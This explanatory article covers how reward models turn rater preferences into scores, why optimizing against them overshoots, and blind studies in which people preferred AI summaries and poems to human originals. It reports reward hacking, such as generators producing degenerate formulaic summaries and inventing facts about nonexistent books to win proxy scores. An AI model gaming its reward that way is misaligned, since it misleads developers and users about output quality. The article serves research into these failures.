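# What reward models learn when raters prefer AI outputs to human originals

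## Reward models and supernormal stimuli

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores text or images, giving higher scores to the outputs people tend to choose. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person, called a rater, picks one of two answers to the same request. Training adjusts the model's scores to agree with the raters' picks. The developers then adjust a chatbot or an image generator so that its outputs score higher, a step called preference training. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it became famous through the release of ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training language models.

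Researchers have also compared AI outputs with human originals, such as a poem by a famous poet, a published story, or a photograph of a real face. In blind comparisons, where participants aren't told which item came from AI, the AI item often wins. Its win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Participants may be responding to quality, to ease and familiarity, or to a single cue that training has exaggerated more than any human author would. The last case would resemble what biologists call a supernormal stimulus, an artificial object that draws a stronger response than the natural one by exaggerating a cue. What a reward model learns from these preferences depends on which explanation is right, and the arithmetic of the method makes the explanations hard to tell apart.

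### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every item a hidden strength, a positive number p, and sets the chance that a judge picks A over B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, with r free to take any value, turns this into

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

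The number r is the reward. To compute it, developers add a small layer to a language model that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. Training then reduces −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons. This loss is close to zero when the chosen output scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when the rejected output scores much higher.

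Inverting the formula turns a win rate into a reward gap, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. A 62% win rate means odds of 62 to 38 and a gap of about 0.49. A 75% win rate gives 1.10, and 90% gives 2.20. The gap depends only on the win rate, so 62% gives the same gap whether every rater finds A slightly better and wavers, or 62% of raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. It is also the same whether A won because it was accurate or because it was a tidy list. The reasons affect what the reward model learns only through patterns across many comparisons. If lists keep winning whether or not the answers are accurate, the model learns to reward lists.

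The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning alone. This matters a good deal for comparisons with human work, because any feature shared by both outputs in every pair cancels out, and the choices don't show whether people like it.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, list assumptions that reinforcement learning from human feedback inherits from economics and control theory, including that preferences exist, that numbers can capture them, and that a higher measured reward means better behaviour. Preference training depends most on the third. Lambert and colleagues describe the reward model as a target for optimization and deny that it accurately represents human values, partly because it pools the choices of many crowdworkers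 into one function.

During preference training the generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Left alone, this can wreck a good model, so developers add a cost for moving away from the starting distribution. The cost is a multiple β of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has drifted from another. The goal becomes the largest possible value of

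average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the new model often produces outputs the starting model would almost never produce. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this KL penalty. In methods such as direct preference optimization, which fit the generator to the raters' choices without a separate reward model, β limits the drift in a similar way.

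The best solution multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. (The goal above equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the new model and this distribution, so it is largest when the two match.) With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.49 multiplies the odds of A against B by e^4.9, or roughly 130. If the starting model produced A and B equally often, then after ideal training A appears more than 99% of the time, although 38% of the raters' choices went to B.

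### A worked example of exaggeration

Let x measure a feature that raters like, such as the vividness of a story's imagery, scaled so that x follows a standard normal distribution, N(0,1), across the starting model's outputs. Suppose the reward model has learned the reward 0.5x, so that an output one unit more vivid than its rival wins about 62% of the time. Let β be 0.1.

By the rule above, the trained model's distribution is proportional to e^(−x²/2) × e^(5x). Completing the square gives e^(−(x−5)²/2) times a constant, so the distribution is N(5,1). The bell curve keeps the same spread but shifts five standard deviations to the right, a distance equal to the slope of the reward divided by β.

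Raters saw almost no outputs near x = 5. Only about 2% of the starting model's outputs have x above 2, and about three in ten million have x above 5. The reward of 2.5 at x = 5 is extrapolated from lower values of x, where vividness helped.

Suppose the real value of an output is x − x²/6. This curve rises from x = −2 to x = 2, so a straight line is a reasonable summary of the raters' preferences. The curve peaks at x = 3 and then falls. If the trained model has mean m, its expected real value is m − (m² + 1)/6.

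| KL coefficient β | Mean of x after training | Expected learned reward | Expected real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.17 |
| 0.167 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.0625 | 8 | 4.0 | −2.83 |

The learned reward keeps rising down the table, while the real value peaks at a mean of 3 and then drops. Training past that peak is overoptimization, in which the score improves while real preference or quality falls. Lambert considers it impossible to remove this problem completely because the reward is a learned approximation.

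The example also shows that a generator can overshoot the best point by a wide margin and still beat the human original in a blind comparison. Suppose the log-odds of a rater's choice equal half the difference in real value, which matches the learned slope near x = 0, and that human originals also cluster near x = 0. The reward model predicts that an output at x = 5 will beat one at x = 0 about 92% of the time. Raters actually choose it about 60% of the time, and they would choose an output at x = 3 over the one at x = 5 about 58% of the time. The numbers are invented and real outputs have thousands of features, but the argument doesn't depend on a strange reward model or careless raters.

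### Gulls, sticklebacks and peak shift

The ethologist Niko Tinbergen spent years studying which features of an object animals respond to, and his methods carry over rather well to reward models. Tinbergen (1948) argued in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* that an innate response depends on a few features, the "sign stimuli", and that the animal ignores the rest. In one experiment, his group placed model fish in the territories of more than 20 male sticklebacks. The males attacked crude shapes with red undersides much more intensely than accurate models that lacked the male's red belly. Similarly, English robins holding territories attacked a loose tuft of red feathers but left alone a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

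The effects of several such cues usually add up. Tinbergen compared an animal's readiness to respond with the level of a reservoir, where only the total amount matters, whatever the mixture. A reward score combines features in the same way by design, so a value of 0.49 can reflect accuracy or formatting. To isolate the effect of one feature, Tinbergen compared two dummies that differed only in that feature.

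He was also wary of letting animals choose between two dummies side by side. When both kinds of male courted at once, female grayling butterflies accepted males without scent organs as readily as normal ones, apparently because the normal males' scent had already aroused them. When the males were presented in turn, the normal ones did markedly better, though the number of tests was small.

The best-known example of a supernormal stimulus comes from experiments on gull chicks, which beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck showed newly hatched herring gulls a series of model heads, each altered slightly, and watched how the chicks' pecking changed. The chicks responded most strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, which hardly resembled a head. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks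 Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison with 31 incubator-hatched chicks of a related species. The rod drew an average of 21.74 pecks in 30 seconds, about a quarter more than the 17.13 drawn by a flat card model of an adult's head.

More exaggeration did not always increase pecking. When Ross-Smith offered 54 other chicks rods from 1 to 12 millimetres thick, pecking peaked at about 18.6 for rods of 3 and 4.5 millimetres. It fell to 15.7 at 12 millimetres and 13.3 at 1 millimetre.

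Nobody is sure why chicks like the rod. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled the bill as a crouching chick sees it from below, but Ross-Smith's model of that view did no better than the ordinary profile. Her experiments gave some support to the idea that thin, red, striped things look like food to chicks. If that is right, the most famous supernormal stimulus works partly by resembling food, and is not an exaggerated bill.

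The view from below has another difficulty. Ross-Smith points out that chicks of several other gulls, including the laughing gull, also show supernormal pecking, although the adults of those species have no red spot. Researchers have also predicted supernormal effects that did not appear. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers played cuckoo begging calls to barn swallows. They expected the parents to bring more food, but the males brought less.

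The spot colour that gull chicks seemed to prefer depended on the design of the test. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated the original procedure and found, as Tinbergen's own data had shown, that chicks pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. When they presented every colour equally often, red drew more pecks than black, according to an account in Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*. Which comparisons people run, and how often, can determine which feature looks attractive, and this also applies to a reward model's training data.

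Animals can also learn to prefer exaggerated stimuli. If a pigeon is rewarded for responding to one colour of light and taught not to respond to a neighbouring colour, it later responds most strongly to a colour slightly beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. This is called peak shift. The usual explanation, which *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* (2020) sets out for pigeons, is that training produces a bell curve of attraction around the rewarded colour and another of inhibition around the unrewarded colour. Subtracting the inhibition from the attraction shifts the peak. The shift can be slight. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023), bumblebees visited the shifted stimulus about as often as the rewarded one.

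Bradley-Terry training has an exact counterpart. Suppose the outputs raters choose have x distributed as N(0.25,1) and the outputs they reject have x distributed as N(−0.25,1), independently of each other. The reward that fits these choices best is the logarithm of the chosen density divided by the rejected density, which equals 0.5x, the reward in the worked example. This reward has no peak and keeps rising with x, even beyond the chosen outputs' average of 0.25.

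A pigeon's response eventually falls as the stimulus becomes more extreme, whereas the reward model's score keeps rising. The score would have a peak if the training data included rejected outputs on both sides of the chosen ones. Animal experiments suggest the same, since *When time matters* (2026) explains that unrewarded stimuli on both sides of the rewarded one should cancel each other's influence and leave no shift. For a reward model, that means giving raters the chance to reject overly vivid stories.

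The analogy holds for the basic structure: a response forms on a limited range of objects, and somebody then builds objects outside that range. It breaks down because the chick itself prefers the rod, whereas in the worked example the raters like x = 5 less than x = 3 and only the reward model ranks them the other way. Fresh comparisons would expose that extrapolation error, but not a true supernormal stimulus for people, because raters would keep choosing it. Biologists can also say that the chick's pecking fails to serve its purpose, since a rod delivers no fish. Nobody has an equally firm account of what liking a poem is for, and calling a popular AI poem supernormal assumes one.

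In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) brought this worry into machine learning with social media in mind. He described clickbait and endless feeds as "super-stimuli", engineered to attract people through evolved instincts without providing the benefit those instincts evolved to secure. He criticized the paradigm of revealed preferences, which treats whatever people choose as what they truly want, and argued that it becomes incoherent once designers can engineer objects to influence the choice.

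Lehman built a small simulation to demonstrate his argument. An agent moves around a grid looking for cells that meet its needs, and each cell has a salience (how attractive it is) and a replenishment rate (how quickly it satisfies the need). In the supportive version, more salient cells satisfy needs faster. The adversarial version adds cells that look like excellent sources of belonging but replenish it slowly, and the agent is programmed to return to the most salient cell in its memory. The simulation clearly illustrates how a reward score can diverge from real value, but it doesn't test Lehman's argument, because he built the gap between attraction and benefit into the grid.

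### Four explanations for a preference

People may prefer an AI output to a human original because it does the task better, for example by giving a clearer answer or a more accurate summary. In that case, a reward model that scores the AI output higher has learned something about quality. Raters should still prefer the output after reading carefully and checking the facts, and expert judges should prefer it too.

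Raters may also prefer the AI output because it is easier to take in or more typical. People tend to like things more when they are easy to take in (processing fluency) or close to the average or most expected example of their kind (typicality). If this explains the preference, it should be strongest among people who read quickly or know the form poorly.

Another explanation is that the output exaggerates a feature raters like, taking it beyond the range of human originals, as the trained model does in the worked example.

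Finally, the comparison may have been unfair to the human original, which may have been shortened, taken out of context, or shown to people it wasn't written for. A preference for the AI output would then reflect the choice of comparison more than the quality of the output. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same result.

Ease and exaggeration both suggest a superficial appeal, but they predict different patterns of liking. If typicality drives the preference, liking should be highest near the centre of the human range and fall off on both sides. If exaggeration drives it, liking should continue to rise past the edge of that range. The two also have different effects in training. If the reward 0.5x in the worked example is replaced with −0.1x², which favours the average, and β stays at 0.1, the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation shrinks from 1 to about 0.58. This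 makes outputs more alike, while the reward 0.5x makes them more extreme and leaves their spread unchanged. Anyone who can measure x in both human and AI work can look for the difference.

A blind study can help sort out these explanations for its own participants, but it does not by itself show what any reward model learned. The participants are seldom the raters who supplied the training data, and they may have different tastes, instructions and amounts of time. The training comparisons are usually different too. In the standard setup that Lambert describes, both items in a pair are outputs sampled for the same prompt, so raters never compare an output with the human original. If every sampled poem rhymes, the raters' choices don't show whether they prefer rhyme to free verse. The reward model's score for a free-verse original then comes from the underlying language model and from features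 the original shares with outputs that raters preferred. Testing what the reward model learned requires scoring both works with it, and then scoring versions that differ in one feature at a time, much as Tinbergen did with his painted fish.

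## Summaries preferred to the human-written ones

In most preference data, both items in a pair come from a model, but raters in an early OpenAI study often compared a model's output with a human original. The study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), used posts from the discussion site Reddit, where writers often add a short summary headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The researchers kept 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships.

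The team first trained language models to imitate the Redditors' summaries. It then hired raters to compare pairs of summaries of the same post, trained a reward model on their choices, and used the reward model for preference training with a KL penalty. Of the 64,832 comparisons in the dataset, about 28,000 were between a Redditor's summary and a model's, by the counts in the study's appendix, so the reward model trained directly on choices between human and AI work.

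In an earlier OpenAI project, raters liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. To avoid repeating this, Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and asked them to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. On a test set, these raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

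### Win rates and length

The smaller preference-trained model, with 1.3 billion parameters, beat the Redditors' summaries in 61% of comparisons, and the larger one, with 6.7 billion, beat them in about 70%. A model ten times the size of the smaller one, trained only to imitate the Redditors' summaries, won 43%.

Some of the preference for model summaries came from length. The preference-trained models wrote summaries near the top of the allowed range, and a longer summary can cover more. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the raters' choice from which model wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. For summaries of equal length, where that logarithm is zero, the regression predicted that the larger model would beat the human-written summaries about 65% of the time. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over an imitation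 model of the same size.

The rest of the preference seems to reflect quality as the rating instructions defined it. Raters gave the top overall mark, 7 out of 7, to 45% of the larger model's summaries, 23% of the Redditors' and 20% of the same-size imitation model's. The larger model's biggest advantage over the imitation model was in coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary contains.

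The human originals were easy to beat, though, because a TL;DR is often a quick note. The researchers decided that collecting a large set of carefully written summaries would cost too much. Their tests on news articles show how much the choice of original can matter. Raters gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7, and the human-written reference summary 5.54. In 20 of the 143 cases they checked, the researchers found that raters had favoured the opening sentences by three points or more. Thirteen of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point, since editors often write such highlights for readers who have already seen the headline. Ten contained information that wasn't in the article.

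### Training past the peak

The researchers also tested how far they could optimize against a reward model. They trained a range of generators against an earlier one with 1.3 billion parameters, using weaker and weaker KL penalties, and had raters compare the results with the Redditors' summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the raters' approval fell further behind the reward model's predictions, and eventually raters liked the summaries less as their scores rose.

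The study's two final models had KL divergences of 18 and 14 nats from their starting points (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms). The most heavily trained generator in this experiment reached 250 nats, or more than 5 nats per token for a 48-token summary. At that level, the tokens it chose were typically over a hundred times more likely under the trained model than under the starting model.

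The generator's summaries were strange. One Redditor had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The summary of his post begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The other published examples follow much the same template, including the misspellings. Somebody "stubbornly" does something "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", this is "negatively effecting" several areas of life, and the summary ends with "pls halp" or something similar. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the post.

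These summaries also read like a caricature of good coverage, with a person, a problem, a reason, a consequence and a request packed into every one. Raters disliked them even as the reward model's score kept rising, so the summaries weren't a supernormal stimulus for the raters.

### What the reward model had learned

To find out what the final reward models responded to, the researchers asked raters to improve existing summaries with small edits. They checked how often the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher than the original, and how often other raters chose it.

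| Edited version compared with the original | Reward model scored the edit higher | Raters chose the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Shorter | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| All edits | 83.7% | 85.6% |

The study's main text gives slightly different figures, but the pattern is the same. The reward model recognized improvements almost as well as people did, except when the improvement made the summary shorter. It had also learned something about meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.4% of the time.

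Cruder changes that shouldn't improve a summary sometimes raised its score. When a post's title was used as the summary, the larger reward model scored it higher with the title repeated about 42% of the time. In another test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of Redditors' summaries of posts from r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and aren't asking for advice. The larger reward model scored the version with the question higher about a quarter of the time, and the smaller one did so about two-thirds of the time.

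Most of the training posts came from relationship forums, where people usually want advice, so a good summary often ends with a question. The smaller reward model apparently learned to reward the question whether or not it fitted. The generator that kept writing "pls halp" was trained with an earlier version of that model, so linking the two results is a guess. If the guess is right, this is a clear case of training exaggerating a cue that had once been useful.

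### A larger reward model in place of people

Having people rate outputs at every stage of many training runs would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimized a generator against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which stood in for true quality.

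They optimized in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. Best-of-n sampling leaves it alone, draws n answers to each prompt, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model as log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score R set to zero at the start, the results fitted two formulas:

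Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients have different values in the two formulas, but in both, α determines how much the gold score gains from optimization, and β determines how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty, which is usually also written β.) Gao and colleagues connect α with noise in the proxy. Selecting outputs by a noisy score favors some that score too high by chance, so true quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. They attribute β mostly to outputs outside the range of the proxy's training data, where its scores are no longer reliable. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

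The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). Its height there is α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold score changes as follows.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

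The first ten samples bring most of the benefit, and going from 147 to 60,000 samples loses a third of it. Halving β would double both the distance to the peak and its height. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of βd. Reinforcement learning typically reaches a much higher KL divergence before it peaks than sampling does, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimization under the two methods.

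The invented example of vivid stories, where real value rises and then falls as vividness grows, follows the best-of-n formula exactly. Shifting a standard normal distribution by m produces a KL divergence of m²/2. If d is the square root of that divergence, m equals √2 × d, and the gain in real value is d(√2 − d/3). Real experiments need not fit the formula so neatly, but Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

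In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the generator from moving as far from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The two studies together show that the same reward model can first help a generator beat the human originals and later give its highest scores to worse text.

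A gold model's scores can differ from a person's judgment, however, as one published example shows. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, so the gold model correctly ranked it below the sponge. But the best of 30,000, which described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability", got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

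Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Reward models also tend to resemble one another, and their gold and proxy models shared an architecture. If both overrate the same things, the gold score will understate the damage from optimizing against the proxy.

### Combining several reward models

If each reward model makes its own mistakes, it should be harder for a generator to exploit several at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in a similar gold-model set-up in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and used the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

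Taking the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models, or penalizing disagreement among them, eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. With noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75%. Averaging the scores still led to overoptimization under noisy labels, because one reward model that badly overrates an output can raise the average. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and disagreement-penalty methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A KL penalty alone had to be 20 times larger to prevent overoptimization, and it considerably reduced performance.

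In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic. Using human preference data, including the Reddit summaries, they found that reward models with nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data could score optimized outputs very differently. When two reward models were built on language models from separate pretraining runs, they ranked different summaries first out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles of reward models from separate pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run.

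Even combining several reward models didn't solve the problem, because all the models trained on the summary data overrated verbose summaries. The generator became too verbose however the researchers combined the scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formalizes this result. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel, but a shared bias remains and the generator settles on the biased average.

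### Overoptimization in current training

The problem persists with more recent methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model, shows similar degradation at high KL divergences, sometimes before the generator has completed one pass through its training data. Collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model helps, but a 2025 study by Wolf and colleagues found that the benefit shrinks with each round.

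The decline in quality can be much milder than the 2020 summaries suggest. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained generators of 1 to 2 billion parameters against small reward models and checked the results with two larger ones. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward did not show up in the larger models' scores. Those scores mostly levelled off instead of collapsing, which the researchers credit to the KL penalty. Because the study used larger models as the judges of quality, people might still have noticed a decline.

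The same study found that two reward models trained on the same pool of comparisons can learn very different things. One was based on a Qwen language model and the other on a Llama model, and they were equally accurate on held-out pairs. Generators trained against the Qwen-based reward model invented details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Generators trained against the Llama-based one left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen-based model gave higher scores to confident detail, while the Llama-based model favored responses that appeared diligent.

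Combining the two by rewarding the lower score didn't help. The generator's win rate over its starting model, according to language-model judges, was 61.4%, compared with 66.6% with a single reward model. Adding training data reduced the unsupported share of the gain in best-of-64 sampling from 42% with 5,000 pairs to 17% with 80,000.

Developers often edit the reward model to correct an unwanted behavior, but a short trial run can mislead them about the edit's effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, predicted the effects of such edits from samples taken before training. They predicted almost perfectly how the edits would rank by the unsupported reward each produced over the first 30 steps (rank correlation 0.94). By step 200, the ranking of their experimental edits had reversed, although real upgrades to the reward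 model kept their order.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which optimizing against a flawed reward model could make quality rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the outputs that optimization makes more common.

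In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) used items that several people had rated, including summaries and translations, to predict how human-rated quality changes as high-scoring items get more weight. Their formula, A√KL + B × KL, has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, with B in place of −β. It predicted the ratings of new items better than simpler rules did, but they tested it only up to a KL divergence of 0.1. The summarization models of 2020 had already reached a divergence of at least 14.

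## Poems in the style of famous poets

Raters can check a summary against the post it came from, but they have nothing to check a poem against, so it is harder to tell why they prefer one poem to another. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, report the best-known blind comparison of this kind, between poems by ChatGPT-3.5 and poems by ten poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky.

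For each poet, the researchers chose five fairly short poems that weren't especially famous. They then asked ChatGPT to "write a short poem in the style of" that poet and kept the first five results, regardless of quality. This gave them 50 human originals and 50 AI imitations.

### Two experiments

In the first experiment, 1,634 participants each read ten poems, five by one of the poets and five AI imitations of that poet, and guessed which were which. Of their 16,340 guesses, 46.6% were correct, slightly worse than chance. They judged the AI poems human-written more often than the real ones. The five poems they least often judged human-written were all by real poets, Nature Asia reported.

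Few of the participants knew much about poetry. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), a reply by a computer scientist at New York University, reports that about 90% read poetry a few times a year or less and that two-thirds weren't at all familiar with their assigned poet. The more experienced readers did not do measurably better.

In the second experiment, 696 participants rated ten poems on 14 seven-point scales, including how beautiful, moving, meaningful and good each poem was. One group read that a named poet had written the poems, and another that an AI program had. The third group, of 230 people, learned nothing about the author and guessed after rating each poem.

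Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the data from this experiment in *Beauty Is Human*. The third group rated the quality of the AI poems 5.30 on average and the human poems 4.18. But participants who thought they were reading named poets gave ratings 0.81 points higher than those who thought they were reading AI, in line with label studies of paintings and music. Part of that difference may come from the poets' fame, since the human label always included a well-known name.

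Readers were also more likely to believe that a person wrote a poem if they liked it. For each extra point that readers in the third group gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to then call it human, whether a person or an AI had written it. At that rate, a 1.12-point advantage in ratings would lead them to call the AI poems human about 13 percentage points more often than the real ones, but the actual difference was 6 points (61% against 55%). Something else about the AI poems probably made readers suspicious, though not enough to cancel out how much they liked them. Suspecting that a machine wrote a poem may also have led readers to rate it lower.

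The ratings cover only five human poems and five AI poems, and the two sets weren't matched by poet. The human poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, while the AI poems imitated the other five poets. The study therefore compared ChatGPT's imitation of Whitman with real Chaucer, and four of the five Chaucer texts in the full collection are in Middle English. With hundreds of raters, the averages for these ten poems are precise, but another ten poems might have produced a different gap.

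### Simple poems and difficult poets

Porter and Machery think readers preferred the AI poems partly because those poems were more straightforward. Readers without the time or interest for close analysis can still grasp an AI poem's image, mood or theme, whereas the human poems reward study. When participants in the first experiment explained their guesses about authorship, they used the phrase "doesn't make sense" more often for human poems than for AI ones, and some apparently mistook a human poem's complexity for incoherence produced by a machine.

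This explanation relies on processing fluency, and it fits the comments well. But the comments come from the first experiment and the ratings from the second, so they can't show that the readers who found a human poem confusing were the ones who rated it low.

Davis accepts the explanation and adds that preferring a cheery, shallow poem may be reasonable. But he found the AI poems staggeringly banal, with no original thought, metaphor or phrase in any of the fifty, except perhaps in one about a greedy merchant who repents. One line he singles out describes art as a beacon "that helps us to cope and to cope". He considers it close to an objective truth that the real Whitman poem he quotes is better than its imitation. This is one reader's judgment, and it wasn't blind, because he knew which poems came from ChatGPT.

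Davis also doubts that the comparison was fair to the human poets. The real poems tend to be difficult and "spiky", and he suspects that few of these poets were writing for mass appeal. He suggests that poems by Longfellow, Tennyson, Housman, Kipling, Frost, Edna St. Vincent Millay, Dorothy Parker or Brian Bilston might have done better. If he is right, the size of the AI advantage depends heavily on which human originals are used, as it did with the summaries.

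The literary critic I. A. Richards described a similar experiment in *Practical Criticism* (1929). He gave his students thirteen poems without the authors' names and asked for their criticism. Davis quotes George Orwell's 1944 account of the results. The students had plenty of praise for a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes, which one of them compared to Keats, and for a sentimental ballad by "Woodbine Willie", an army chaplain. They were cool towards a sonnet by John Donne and sneered at a poem by D. H. Lawrence. One student called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst he had ever read.

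Orwell picked out the comments that startled him, so his account doesn't measure average opinion. But it shows that readers can prefer accessible verse to admired verse when humans wrote both. The reception of Donne's sonnet is also a reason to doubt that rhyme and metre alone win readers over.

### ChatGPT's default form

The AI poems are easy to follow and very similar to one another. Davis set aside one of the fifty because ChatGPT had only quoted the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. All but two of the other 49 alternate stressed and unstressed syllables. Forty-two consist of four-line stanzas, five are Shakespearean sonnets and two are single couplets. All but six use the simplest rhyme schemes, mostly AABB or ABAB. Their vocabulary is easier than that of the human poems, and they contain no literary or historical allusions.

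Davis used these regularities to build a simple rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule is right about 88% of the time for both the AI poems and the human ones. It misclassifies six human poems, Shakespeare's five sonnets and one poem by Allen Ginsberg, so it gets 44 of the 45 human poems by other poets right. Davis wrote the rule after seeing the poems, which inflates its accuracy on them, but it also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in a printed anthology.

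Participants did worse than chance at telling the AI poems from the human ones, although a one-sentence rule can sort most of them correctly. They hadn't seen any labelled examples, and Davis expects that seeing five of each kind would have raised their scores sharply. The word "indistinguishable" in the title of Porter and Machery's paper is therefore accurate for readers who don't know what ChatGPT's poems usually look like.

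The same habits appear in much larger samples. For *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 5,760 poems in 24 forms and styles and compared them with human poems from two large poetry websites.

| Feature | Human poems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanzas with four lines | 16.7% | 66.8% | 59.6% |
| Poems with at least one end rhyme | 65.0% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
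| Average share of lines that rhyme | 29.5% | 63.9% | 65.2% |
| Mainly iambic metre (sample checked by hand) | just under 40% | almost 74% | about 53% |

The two collections don't contain the same mix of forms, so the gaps are approximate. But the default style also appeared when the prompt called for something else. When asked for a limerick, which normally has five lines, GPT-4 once wrote five rhymed four-line stanzas.

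Whitman is a good test because his style uses neither rhyme nor regular four-line stanzas. In *Bits of Grass*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2023) asked several GPT models for poems in his style and mostly got rhymed four-line stanzas, even after telling the models to avoid them. When they put 17 of Whitman's own poems in the prompt, only about a quarter of GPT-4's poems departed from this pattern. GPT-4 could reproduce several of Whitman's poems almost word for word, so ignorance of his work doesn't explain the result.

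Human poets also write rhymed, metrical stanzas. As Walsh and colleagues note, most English verse before the twentieth century was iambic, and a traditional ballad rhymes as steadily as anything by ChatGPT. So the style is a poor example of exaggeration, at least in its form. It looks more like typicality, since occasional readers probably expect a poem to rhyme. The models are unusual in how often they use it.

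### Newer models and other languages

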